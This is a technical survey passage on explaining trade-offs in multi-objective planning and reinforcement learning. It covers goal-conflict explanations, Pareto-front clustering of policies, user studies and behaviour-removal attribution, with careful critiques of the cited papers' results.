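An exclusion $A \Rightarrow \neg B$ means that every plan achieving all the goals in $A$ misses at least one goal in $B$. The exclusion holds exactly when $A \cup B$ is unsolvable, and neither side contains an unnecessary goal exactly when $A \cup B$ is minimal. One minimal unsolvable set therefore represents several exclusions. Delivering the first package rules out delivering both of the others, delivering the first two rules out delivering the third, and so on for all eight ways to divide three goals between two sides.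 With 16 units of fuel, delivering the first package no longer rules out delivering both of the others.

Most problems have several conflicts, and they overlap. In one of Eifler and colleagues' examples, a lift system has four passengers and these minimal unsolvable subsets:

$$\{p_0, p_2\}, \quad \{p_1, p_2\}, \quad \{p_2, p_3\}, \quad \{p_0, p_1, p_3\}$$

If someone asks why the plan doesn't transport $p_2$, the answer is that nobody else could then travel. Transporting $p_3$ rules out $p_2$ but still leaves room for either $p_0$ or $p_1$. The paper says that nobody else could travel with $p_3$ either, which contradicts its own list and shows that even four short sets are easy to misread.

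A property can also concern how a plan achieves its goals. Users can ask that two packages travel in the same truck, or that no truck use a certain road, and the program turns each request into an extra goal. One example answer is that avoiding a busy road would make it impossible to deliver everything with one truck. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (2020) extended the properties to temporal logic formulas, which can express conditions such as the order of deliveries.

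To find all the conflicts, the program can start with the full set of goals and remove them one at a time until a planner succeeds, or start with none and add them. Either way, the number of planner calls can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Eifler and colleagues tested this on 1,517 benchmark tasks, with a budget of a quarter, a half or three quarters of what achieving every goal requires. Their best variant found all the conflicts in 1,026 tasks at the lowest budget and 580 at the highest. A planner that only found the most valuable achievable goals solved 1,088 and 705 tasks at those budgets. The lists of conflicts were often short, but one task had 3,060 conflicts.

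### Properties of policies with uncertain outcomes

In all these tasks, each action has a single known outcome, so a plan either has a property or lacks it. When outcomes are uncertain, the same policy may avoid a thunderstorm on one flight and hit it on the next. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, therefore give each property a threshold. A property of policy $\pi$ takes one of two forms:

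$$P^{\pi}(\text{reach } G) \geq \alpha \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_c^{\pi}(s_0) \leq \beta$$

The first form of goal requires the policy to reach condition $G$ with probability at least $\alpha$, and the second requires its expected total of cost $c$ to be at most $\beta$. A goal of avoiding a forbidden area fits the first form if the model includes a flag that starts true and becomes false when the agent enters that area. Steinmetz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies that are certain to reach the destination eventually.

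In their example, an aircraft crosses a grid to an airport. Each move takes one unit of time and has a one-in-five chance of drifting one square to the left of its target. The fastest policy takes 2.45 units on average. The user would like to avoid both thunderstorms and heavy traffic, and two other policies offer different compromises:

| Policy | Chance of avoiding thunderstorms | Chance of avoiding heavy traffic |
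|---|---|---|
| Red | about 0.78 | 0.168 |
| Green | 0.752 | 0.36 |

No policy has a better chance than red of avoiding the storms. Green's chance is about three percentage points lower, but it is more than twice as likely as red to avoid traffic. If the user requires a higher chance of avoiding traffic than green's 0.36, no policy has any chance of avoiding the storms. The aircraft also can't avoid the storms if its expected flight time is limited to 3 units, and with a limit of 5 units its chance of avoiding them is at most 0.752.

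People may not know in advance which threshold they need, so they can list several for the same quantity. Suppose the recipient enters two limits on time and two on collisions for the delivery robot:

| | At most 0.5 collisions | At most 0.2 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **At most 9 minutes** | Possible (route B) | Impossible |
| **At most 6 minutes** | Impossible | Impossible |

Each limit is achievable alone, so by the earlier definition all three impossible pairs would be minimal. But the pair in the bottom right is redundant, because it is stricter than two pairs that are already impossible. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore compare sets by how strict they are. One set is a relaxation of another if each of its properties matches or is looser than a property in the other set. A set is minimal if it is unsolvable but becomes solvable under every relaxation that the user's list allows. This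 leaves two conflicts: nine minutes with 0.2 collisions, and six minutes with 0.5.

If the recipient now asks why her parcel won't arrive within nine minutes, the robot can answer that every route that quick has more than 0.2 collisions. This is true for any value of $k$, but it doesn't fully explain why the robot chose C. She learns that a quicker delivery would mean more collisions, but not why the robot rejected that trade-off. It passed over route B, which would have arrived in eight minutes, because it counts a collision as ten minutes.

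The answer also depends on which goals she lists. If she had entered only the 0.5 limit, the program would have found no conflict with the nine-minute goal. Thresholds don't show by how much a route misses a limit, since a route with 0.21 collisions fails the 0.2 limit just as a route with 0.8 does.

### Testing one set at a time

The first of Steinmetz and colleagues' two algorithms is similar to the one for plans. It picks a set of properties that it hasn't yet classified as solvable or unsolvable and tests whether any policy has them all. Each test solves a mixed-integer program like the one Sukkerd and colleagues use, with extra constraints for the probabilities. If the set is solvable, so are all its relaxations, and if it is unsolvable, so is every stricter set. The algorithm stops when it has classified every set and returns the unsolvable ones that can't be relaxed further without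 becoming solvable.

The four limits above form eight sets to classify, counting single limits and pairs of one time limit with one collision limit. Nine minutes with 0.2 collisions tests as unsolvable, so six minutes with 0.2 is unsolvable too. Nine minutes with 0.5 collisions tests as solvable, so each of those two limits is also solvable alone. The algorithm then tests six minutes with 0.5 collisions and each of the two stricter limits alone, which brings the total to five tests for all eight sets. In practice, it orders the tests so that each conflict is already minimal when reported, which lets a user start reading before the algorithm finishes.

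### Computing the whole front first

The second algorithm computes the Pareto front of all deterministic policies before anyone asks a question. The program can then check any set of limits by looking for a point on the front that meets them all.

Checking the points on the front is enough because any policy that meets all the limits is either on the front or matched by a policy there that is at least as good on every objective, and so also meets the limits. If no point on the front meets them, no policy does. Every point on the front is also the value vector of a real policy, so if a point meets the limits, they are achievable. For the delivery robot, the program needs to check only A (5 minutes, 0.8 collisions), B (8 minutes, 0.5 collisions) and C (10 minutes, 0.1 collisions) to find that no policy achieves at most six minutes with at most 0.5 collisions.

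The front must contain only deterministic policies. If the program also allowed random choices between A and C, it would report that eight minutes with 0.4 collisions is possible, even though only the average over many trips could meet those limits.

The algorithm finds the front one point at a time. Each round minimises a weighted sum of the objectives while requiring the new policy to improve on each earlier policy in at least one objective. With $k$ at 10, the first round finds C. A and B tie for the second round, and the third finds whichever is left. D is worse than C on both objectives, so the fourth round has no solution and the search ends. The weights affect only the order in which the algorithm finds the points, so it finds B even though B is unsupported.

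A computer can't enforce "better" exactly, so the program requires an improvement of at least a small amount $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ shortens the search by skipping policies that are nearly the same as earlier ones. It also removes the guarantee, because the program might report a set of limits as impossible when one of the skipped policies would have met them.

### Why explaining can be harder than planning

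Planning problems usually come in a compact form that lists variables instead of states. Thirty yes-or-no variables fit in a few lines but describe about a billion states. Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem against the length of this description. The class EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in exponential time, even if finding a solution might take much longer. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

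Steinmetz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deterministic policy can satisfy a set of properties is EXP-complete for one property and NEXP-complete for two or more. With one property, the planner can optimise the quantity being limited and compare the result with the threshold. For example, if the quickest route takes five minutes, a six-minute limit can be met. With two limits this no longer works, because the quickest route may not be the one with the fewest collisions, and finding those two routes doesn't show whether a third meets both limits.

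The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network contains a tour that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. This problem is known to be NEXP-complete when a small circuit describes the network, instead of a list of its connections. The proof encodes it as a planning problem with two properties.

Ordinary planning under uncertainty is EXP-complete, so explaining the conflicts is harder than finding a policy unless the two problems' complexity classes turn out to be equal. With compact descriptions, this gap appears only if outcomes are uncertain and policies must be deterministic. If the agent may randomise, testing whether properties can be met together is EXP-complete for any number of properties. If outcomes are certain, testing several properties is in the same class as planning.

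### How the two algorithms performed

These results describe the worst case, so Steinmetz and colleagues also ran both algorithms on 1,047 problems from eleven domains, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. Both algorithms used the same solver. The table gives the number of problems for which each algorithm produced the explanation. The totals are sums of the published results.

| Domain | Problems | One set at a time | Front first |
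|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Search and Rescue | 75 | 36 | 0 |
| Random | 108 | 56 | 60 |
| Schedule | 90 | 51 | 54 |
| All eleven domains | 1,047 | 497 | 355 |

Beluga comes from a real company, where parts arrive and go into storage racks, and nobody knows which part a production line will request next. The company wants to serve every line while using few racks and moving few parts between them. The choice of solver affects the results here, and with the best one for each algorithm the counts are 55 and 26. In Search and Rescue, an agent looks for victims on a grid with limited time and fuel. Computing the front first failed on all 75 problems because the front contained too many nearly indistinguishable points.

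Once the front has been computed, each explanation takes a fraction of a second. This could make up for the long time spent computing it if someone asks many questions about the same problem, but Steinmetz and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

Explaining was also harder in practice, since a planner that only maximised the chance of reaching the goal solved 921 of the problems. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from the extra constraints rather than from requiring deterministic policies, because allowing random choices helped only a little. That is true in most domains, including Beluga, where the number of problems solved rose from 50 to 54. In Search and Rescue it rose from 36 to 67, so requiring deterministic policies seems to account for much of the difficulty there.

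### From a conflict to a way out

A list of conflicts shows which goals can't be met together, but people still have to decide which ones to drop. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, add minimal correction sets. Dropping every goal in such a set makes the remaining goals achievable, but dropping only some of them isn't enough. Each correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict, so a program can work out all the sets from the list of conflicts.

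The lift example has four corrections. The user can drop $p_2$ together with any one of the other passengers, or drop the other three and keep $p_2$. The lifts can therefore carry any two of $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_3$, or $p_2$ alone, which is much easier to see from the corrections than from the conflicts. An agent can answer "Why not?" with conflicts and "How can I?" with corrections. Future users at a manufacturing company raised the second question, among others, when the researchers interviewed them.

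Someone who doesn't want to drop any goals may ask why they conflict. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations* answers with the smallest change in resources or deadlines that would remove the conflict, such as a deadline one hour later. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, gives the example of a Mars rover that can't both photograph an area of ice and take a soil sample from a rock with 8 units of energy. With 9 units it can do both, if the scientists give up its X-ray images, a crater photograph and a soil sample from the ice. They can then decide whether to recharge the rover for longer or choose between the ice photograph and the rock sample. The delivery robot could meet both the six-minute and 0.5-collision targets if someone cleared enough boxes from route A to reduce the expected collisions there from 0.8 to 0.5.

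### What people achieved with the explanations

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested the original explanations on crowd workers, 100 for each of three tasks. Participants chose which properties to enforce, saw which ones the resulting plan satisfied, and revised their choice for up to 30 minutes. Half could also ask why a plan lacked a property or why no plan existed, and received the relevant conflicts. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, and more points earned a larger bonus.

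The group with explanations had a higher average score throughout all three tasks, but the difference was not always statistically significant:

| Task | Properties | Conflicts | p-value after 9, 18 and 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon (family errands) | 13 | 25 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Transport (deliveries with limited fuel) | 15 | 37 | 0.46, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Rovers (collecting data on Mars) | 14 | 102 | 0.16, 0.65, 0.88 |

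The evidence is weakest for Rovers, the task with the most conflicts. Eifler and colleagues attribute this partly to inexperience, because people who had used the tool before did better on that task. But even among experienced users, the advantage of explanations was not significant. Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks.

The researchers also removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. They couldn't filter the other group this way because its members had no way to ask questions. People who ask questions are probably more engaged, so part of the explanation group's advantage may come from who remained in it. Some participants also wanted explanations of things other than conflicts between goals. In the group without explanations, 14% of the suggestions for new explanations concerned the rules of the task, such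 as whether a truck could go back the way it came.

Two studies from 2026 compared versions of the tool with each other, so neither retested whether explanations are better than none. In *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, Schmalz, Groß and colleagues (2026) asked whether people still need example plans once the program has a list of all the conflicts, or minimal unsolvable subsets of goals. A set of goals is achievable exactly when it contains none of these conflicts. Checking this took a few seconds, whereas computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and sometimes five minutes.

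Thirty people used the original tool, 30 used a version without example plans, and 30 used a version with a diagram of the conflicts. Neither change gave a consistent advantage. The only significant difference in scores favoured keeping the example plans (p = 0.022 after 12 minutes), although the paper attributes it to Parent's Afternoon in one passage and to Transport in another. The example plans may have helped because they sometimes achieve goals that the user didn't ask for. With groups of this size, a moderate effect can easily go undetected, so the study is weak evidence that people can do without the example plans.

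Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the menu of questions with a chat. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, a conventional algorithm finds the conflicts and corrections, and the language model puts the result into words. In their experiment, 131 people had 15 minutes for a task with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Out of a possible 27 points, those with the chat averaged 20.8 and those with the menu averaged 20.5. The difference was not significant, but people rated the chat as significantly more helpful.

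In the chat group, but not the menu group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more and tried harder. The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they didn't check whether its answers matched the conflicts that the algorithm had found. The model had 224 conflicts to select from and summarise, so it could easily leave out one that mattered to the user.

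## Summarising the available policies for the person who chooses

A building manager who knows which limits the robot can meet may still have many policies to choose from. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two standard simulated robots, obtaining 80 policies for a running robot with two objectives and 160 for a hopping robot with three. A full list of the hopping robot's objective values has 480 numbers, and few people could choose a policy from it. A chart of the front works well for two objectives but not for five.

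The list also doesn't show how each policy behaves. Mone and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a common test problem in which the value of the treasure a submarine collects is traded off against the time it takes to get there. Their version has treasure on both sides of the starting point, so two policies with nearly the same values can send the submarine in opposite directions. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country, the commander would care a great deal about the direction but couldn't learn it from the value vectors.

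Behaviour can also change abruptly from one policy to the next. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) links these jumps to problems with many objectives, some of which agree while others conflict in different ways.

### Clustering policies by results and by behaviour

*Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) clusters the policies so that a person can compare a few groups instead of every policy. It represents each policy $i$ by its value vector $O_i$ and by a matrix $B_i$ that describes its behaviour.

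To build the matrix, the program runs the policy 50 times and scores each state it visits:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A state scores highly if the choice of action there makes a large difference to later rewards, much like Chen and colleagues' critical states. The score comes from Highlights, a method for making short videos of an agent's most important moments. The program keeps the five highest-scoring states and makes each one a column of $B_i$. In a driving problem, for example, a column holds 25 numbers, five for each of five nearby vehicles. The distances between two policies are then

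$$d_O(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_x (O_i^x - O_j^x)^2}, \qquad d_B(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_x\sum_{y=1}^{5} (B_i^{x,y} - B_j^{x,y})^2}$$

The matrix describes behaviour only roughly, because it records the situations in which the choice of action matters most but not which action the policy takes in them. The formula also compares matrices column by column, so two policies with the same five states in a different order appear to behave differently.

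To judge a clustering, the program calculates a silhouette score for each policy:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the policy's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b(i)$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A policy with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75. A score near 0 means the policy lies between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The clustering's score is the average over all policies, and the program calculates it once with $d_O$ and once with $d_B$.

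A clustering that scores well on values may score badly on behaviour, so finding a good clustering is itself a problem with two objectives. Osika and colleagues solve it with Pareto-Set Analysis (PAN), an evolutionary algorithm that starts with random clusterings, then repeatedly merges, splits and recombines clusters and keeps the best results. It returns a Pareto front of clusterings, so the decision maker has to choose a clustering before using it to choose a policy. Osika and colleagues propose showing decision makers a clustering that compromises between the two scores.

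### Twelve ways to drive on a highway

Osika and colleagues compared PAN with k-medoids, a standard clustering method, which they applied separately to values and to behaviour. They plotted each method's clusterings by their two silhouette scores and measured the area the clusterings covered, starting from the worst possible pair of scores. The largest possible area is 4.

| Environment | PAN | k-medoids |
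|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

Only the difference in Lunar Lander is large. PAN also uses this area to decide which clusterings to keep, so the comparison favours it.

The areas also give an upper bound on the quality of the clusters. A single clustering with scores $S_O$ and $S_B$ covers an area of $(1+S_O)(1+S_B)$. On the highway, the whole set of clusterings covers 1.73, so no clustering can have scored above about 0.32 on both values and behaviour, which means the driving policies don't fall into tidy groups.

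Osika and colleagues compared two ways of clustering 12 policies for a car with three objectives: driving fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. All 12 avoided collisions well, so the choice was between speed and keeping to the right. Clustering the policies by values gave groups that had little in common with those from clustering by behaviour. Most scores on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and around 0 for agreement by chance, were close to 0.

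This could mean that values are a poor guide to behaviour. But the index would also be near 0 if the behaviour matrices were mostly noise, which is possible when each consists of five moments picked from 50 drives through traffic. Building two matrices for the same policy from separate drives, and checking that they are close, would help rule out noise.

The videos are better evidence. The three fastest policies had similar values, and two overtook other cars readily. The third always kept a long way behind the car in front, which Osika and colleagues describe as a cautious style that could be dangerous on a real road. Their compromise clustering still puts all three in one cluster. For people without technical training, they suggest showing only a representative of each cluster, such as its medoid, the member closest on average to the rest. Someone shown only one of these three policies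 would have no reason to suspect that another drove differently.

Osika and colleagues did not test the clusters on users, and they call such studies a critical next step.

### Measuring the gap between values and behaviour

Mone and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, look for pairs of policies that a person should inspect. They say the earlier method is very sensitive to its design choices and works only for agents whose Q-values are available. Even when Q-values are available, the highest and lowest are harder to find if the agent's actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot's joints, because there is no short list of actions to compare.

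The method needs only recordings of 50 runs of each policy. It passes the states and actions from each run through an encoder, a neural network that reduces the run to three numbers. The encoder learns without labels to give similar runs similar numbers. The average over the 50 runs places the policy at a single point in a "behaviour space".

The program then checks whether each policy has the same neighbours in behaviour space as on the Pareto front. One of its two measures, continuity, is

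$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in F_i} \left(r_i(j) - k\right), \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Nk\,(2N-3k-1)$$

$N$ is the number of policies. The set $F_i$ contains the policies that are among the $k$ nearest to policy $i$ on the front but not among the $k$ nearest in behaviour. Each policy $j$ in $F_i$ adds a penalty that depends on $r_i(j)$, its rank by similarity of behaviour to policy $i$. Dividing by $D$ makes totals comparable across sets of different sizes. The other measure, trustworthiness, swaps the two spaces and so penalises policies that behave alike but are far apart on the front. Both measures equal 1 when the neighbourhoods match. Mone and colleagues use $k = 2$.

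| Environment | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running robot | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot | 0.945 | 0.951 |

For the submarine, the encoder could be checked against a simple description of each route: its net movement to the right and its number of downward moves. The results were similar, at 0.57 and 0.50 on the two measures in the first row and 1.00 on both in the second.

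In the two robot problems, policies with similar values usually behaved similarly, but there can be exceptions even when the average is high. With 160 policies and $k = 2$, $D$ is 50,080. If two neighbours on the hopper's front were each last in the other's behavioural ranking, each would add a penalty of 157, and together they would lower continuity by only 0.006. A person choosing between those two policies therefore could not tell from a score of 0.95 whether they behave alike.

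Mone and colleagues therefore also plot each pair of consecutive policies along the front, with the distance between their values on the horizontal axis and the distance between their behaviours on the vertical axis. Pairs with similar values but very different behaviour appear in the upper left. They then watched five episodes of selected policies. Hopper policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. Anyone worried about wear on the robot's joints would probably want to know this, although the objectives don't include movement style. For the running robot, the differences were hard to see even in the selected pair.

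The plot can miss some pairs of close policies because it compares each policy only with the next one in a sequence. The program builds the sequence by moving to the nearest policy it has not yet visited. With three objectives, this sometimes leads to a long jump, and two close policies may never appear together. Plotting every policy against all its near neighbours would avoid the problem.

The encoder also makes errors. In the submarine problem with treasure along one curve, consecutive policies should all be equally far apart in behaviour, but the encoder's distances between them range from 0.2 to 0.55. Averaging over runs can also hide differences between policies. If a policy went left in half of its runs and right in the other half, its average might be close to that of a policy that went straight down.

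Mone and colleagues do not claim that the pairs they find differ in ways that matter, since that depends on what people want. If a difference matters, the problem may be missing an objective, as in the earlier example of the traffic controller and the school. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes policies by a list of meaningful attributes, such as how easily a person can intervene. Such a list is easier to read than three numbers from a neural network, but it only covers differences that somebody thought of in advance.

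### Finding the decisions that separate the options

A manager who knows that two policies behave differently may also want to know where they diverge and which weights lead to each. Wohlrab and colleagues answer both questions for planners by solving the same problem many times with different weights and analysing the results statistically.

In the main example, a robot crosses a building with 69 locations, 16 of them private and 14 semi-private. Running a planner with evenly spread weights on travel time, collisions and intrusiveness produced 215 policies. Each policy became a row in a table, with columns for its weights, its results on these three objectives and what the robot does at each location. Cells are blank for locations the robot never visits.

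They first applied principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. The first two combinations accounted for 44% and 30% of those differences. A chart of the columns on these two combinations showed that travel time and collisions tended to rise together while intrusions fell. The manager's main choice in this building is therefore between privacy and a combination of speed and safety, which would be hard to see in a list of 215 policies.

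Some correlations on the chart give no information about the building. The three weights always add up to 1, so raising one has to lower at least one of the others. Wohlrab and colleagues observe that the weights are negatively correlated and conclude that people have to decide which objectives to prioritise. The same correlations would appear if a single route were best on everything, so the evidence for a trade-off comes from the costs.

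The next step was to cluster the policies. Four clusters gave the highest silhouette score, 0.96, and the researchers named them after looking at their weights and costs:

| Cluster | Share of policies | Typical behaviour at location L11 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidant | 34.9% | Goes on to L12, a private area |
| Intrusiveness-avoidant | 34.4% | Goes on to L13, a public area |
| Fast | 17.7% | Doesn't pass through L11 |
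| Balanced | 13% | Doesn't pass through L11 |

Each cluster's share is the proportion of sampled weights that led to it. It doesn't measure how many people would want that kind of route.

The last column comes from a similar analysis for categories, which finds the decisions that are unusually common in each cluster. It identifies L11 as one of the places where the clusters differ most. A decision tree then predicts what the robot does about L11 from the weights alone. With a high weight on intrusiveness and a low one on collisions, the robot goes from L11 to L13. With a high weight on time and a low one on intrusiveness, it avoids L11. With weights in between, such as 0.4 on time and 0.3 on each of the others, it goes from L11 to L12. The manager can now discuss one junction, instead of 215 routes, with the people who work nearby.

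The tree can also give exact thresholds. In a second example, a fleet of drones looks for targets while trying not to be shot down. At one point in the mission, the fleet descends by two levels if the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, keeps its altitude if the weight is between 0.82 and 0.91, and climbs if it is higher. An operator who raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.8 to be safer would see no change in that decision.

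The analysis still leaves a lot to read. For the robot, 25 of the 35 columns in the table of decisions remained relevant, and a two-dimensional chart captured 78% of the variation. For the drones, 35 of 80 columns remained and the chart captured 56%. *Focusing on What Matters*, by Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues, reports uses of such techniques in software architecture and smart manufacturing as well as robot planning. But Wohlrab and colleagues' 2023 evaluation covered only whether the approach could be applied and how much information it kept, not whether people could use the charts.

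### Policies that a summary leaves out

The clusters a person sees depend on how the program measures similarity. When Wohlrab and colleagues described the drones' actions as numbers, the best clustering of the 200 policies had five clusters, each containing between 16% and 25.5% of them. When they described the same actions as categories, the best clustering had three, containing 81.5%, 9.5% and 9%. The first clustering would suggest to an operator that there are five comparable options, while the second would suggest one normal way to fly and two unusual ones. They sensibly used the second because it represents the actions more explicitly.

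The choice of units also affects how a program clusters routes by value. The three Pareto-optimal delivery routes are A (5 minutes, 0.8 collisions), B (8 minutes, 0.5 collisions) and C (10 minutes, 0.1 collisions). With these numbers, B is 3.0 from A and 2.0 from C, so it is grouped with C. If the program first multiplies collisions by ten, the distances are 4.2 and 4.5, and B is grouped with A. The grouping changes at a factor of about 8.5. The program therefore needs an exchange rate between minutes and collisions, which the person choosing was supposed to decide.

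Route B could disappear in either case. Osika and colleagues require at least two policies in every cluster, so an unusual policy can't have a cluster to itself. If the robot has several slight variants of A and of C but only one route like B, the program would have to put B into one of the larger clusters, whose representative would almost certainly be a variant of A or C. Somebody with a nine-minute deadline who wanted as few collisions as possible would then not see the best route for her. Applying any firm limits before clustering would help, because a nine-minute limit removes C and its variants and makes B easier to notice.

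B may even be missing before the clustering starts. Osika and colleagues obtained their policies from 1,000 sets of linear weights, and Wohlrab and colleagues also varied linear weights. An exact planner with linear weights never chooses an unsupported policy like B, so no summary of the planner's results could include B. Steinmetz and colleagues' method of computing the whole front would find B, but it requires much more computation.

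A different approach is to choose the policies so that nobody loses much by seeing only a few. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for preferences that follow a generalised mean:

$$M_p(\mathbf{V}) = \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \leq 1$$

With $p = 1$, the generalised mean is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, it gives more weight to the lowest value, until only the lowest counts. A small set of policies is an $\alpha$-approximate portfolio if, for every such $p$, its best member achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score. With $\alpha = 0.9$, everyone whose preferences fit the formula can get at least 90% of what the full set would offer them. Clustering doesn't provide this guarantee. However, the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that a generalised mean can't express, such as a nine-minute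 deadline.

The program could also use what it knows about the person to rank the policies for her. *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) does this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a series of decisions. The method uses a person's own decisions to estimate how much weight she gives each objective, then uses those weights to evaluate the Pareto-optimal policies. She doesn't have to compare policies in pairs or put her priorities into numbers.

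The ranking is reliable only if a weighted sum describes the person's preferences. Suppose the person with the nine-minute deadline has always chosen B. No weights make B the best route, so a program might use the weights that bring it closest to being best, which make A and C tie. It would then rank B below both of the routes she has always turned down.

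## Finding which behaviours in a learned policy produce its trade-off

The developer of a chosen policy may still not know which of its behaviours produce the trade-off, such as whether the delivery robot avoids collisions by driving slowly. Reward decomposition would show the value of a single turn on each objective, but not how much a habit contributes over a whole trip. A more direct test is to remove the habit. If collisions then become common, driving slowly was preventing them.

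To remove a habit from a learned policy, a developer can record the policy's behaviour, leave out the recordings that show the habit, and train a copy on the rest. She can't simply delete the habit from the neural network, because it isn't stored in a separate place there. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) explained the decisions of single-objective agents in a similar way. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapted the idea to several objectives by measuring how each removal affects each objective.

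### Removing one behaviour at a time

The procedure runs separately for each set of weights. The trained agent, or expert, first performs 25 runs of up to 500 steps, taking a random action 5% of the time. A program then cuts the runs into 20-step segments that overlap by five steps, which gives 33 segments per full run and up to 825 in total.

The program then passes each segment through the expert's own network and averages the outputs of the last block to get a list of numbers. It uses k-means to group segments with similar lists, and the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. Each group should correspond to one kind of movement, such as a long leap, whereas the methods for summarising a front group whole policies.

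Finally, the program trains one smaller network on all the segments and one more for each cluster, with that cluster's segments left out. If $R_i$ is the return of the full copy on objective $i$ and $R_i^{-c}$ is the return of the copy without cluster $c$, the relative change is

$$\Delta R_i(c) = \frac{R_i - R_i^{-c}}{R_i}$$

A positive number means the return falls when the cluster is missing, so the cluster helped that objective. The overall size of the effect is $\Delta R(c) = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta R_i(c)^2}$.

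Rajapakse and colleagues applied this to three simulated robots, each with three sets of weights. They found 33 clusters in total, so they had to train 42 networks.

### Short hops and long strides

The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with one objective for speed and one for saving energy. With equal weights, its movements fell into three clusters:

| Copy | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
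|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

Without cluster 0 the robot is faster but uses more energy, so that cluster should contain slow, economical movement. Rajapakse and colleagues checked this by watching the segments closest to the centre of each cluster. The robot takes small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two.

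Their discussion reverses this result, which their table and their description of the movements both show. They write that removing cluster 0 improved energy saving and reduced speed, and conclude that the cluster was responsible for the robot's speed.

Removing cluster 1 also makes the robot faster, which is harder to explain because that cluster supposedly contains fast strides. Its strides may be faster than the hops but slower than the copy's average. The average speed in each cluster would show whether this is the case.

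The table also suggests that the expert might do better at equal weights with fewer slow hops. If the weights apply to the returns as printed, the full copy scores (1,781 + 2,129)/2 = 1,955, and the copy without cluster 0 scores 2,100. Each score comes from a single copy, so a developer would want to repeat the training before acting on this difference.

### When both objectives get worse

Ant is a four-legged robot whose two objectives are the distances it covers along the x-axis and the y-axis. With equal weights on the objectives, removing cluster 0 lowers both returns, from 1,713 to 1,474 and from 1,905 to 1,653. The segments in this cluster show the robot moving diagonally at high speed, which helps with both objectives without favouring either.

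Both returns could also fall because the copy had less data to learn from. Rajapakse and colleagues raise this possibility and think the diagonal movement settles the question. Leaving out the same number of segments at random would be a stronger check. If the returns fell just as much, the drop would not be specific to cluster 0.

To separate clusters that shift the trade-off from those that affect performance in general, they calculate a reward attribution score. For two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, it should be

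$$RAS(c) = \left| w_1 \Delta R_1(c) - w_2 \Delta R_2(c) \right|$$

The paper's formula has $\Delta R_1$ in both terms. This must be a mistake, because the printed formula leaves out the second objective and gives every cluster a score of zero when the weights are equal.

The published scores don't all follow the corrected formula either. The HalfCheetah scores match the unweighted difference. Cluster 0, for example, has changes of −0.340 and 0.148 and a score of 0.488, where the formula gives 0.244. The scores for Swimmer, another robot that trades speed against energy, include the weights. Its most influential cluster scores 0.363, so it looks less influential than HalfCheetah's cluster 0. When both use the same formula, Swimmer's cluster scores higher, at 0.363 against 0.244 with weights and 0.726 against 0.488 without. Two of the Ant scores listed under equal weights instead fit weights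 of 0.25 and 0.75. These inconsistencies don't change which cluster comes first for a given robot and set of weights, but they make comparisons between robots unreliable.

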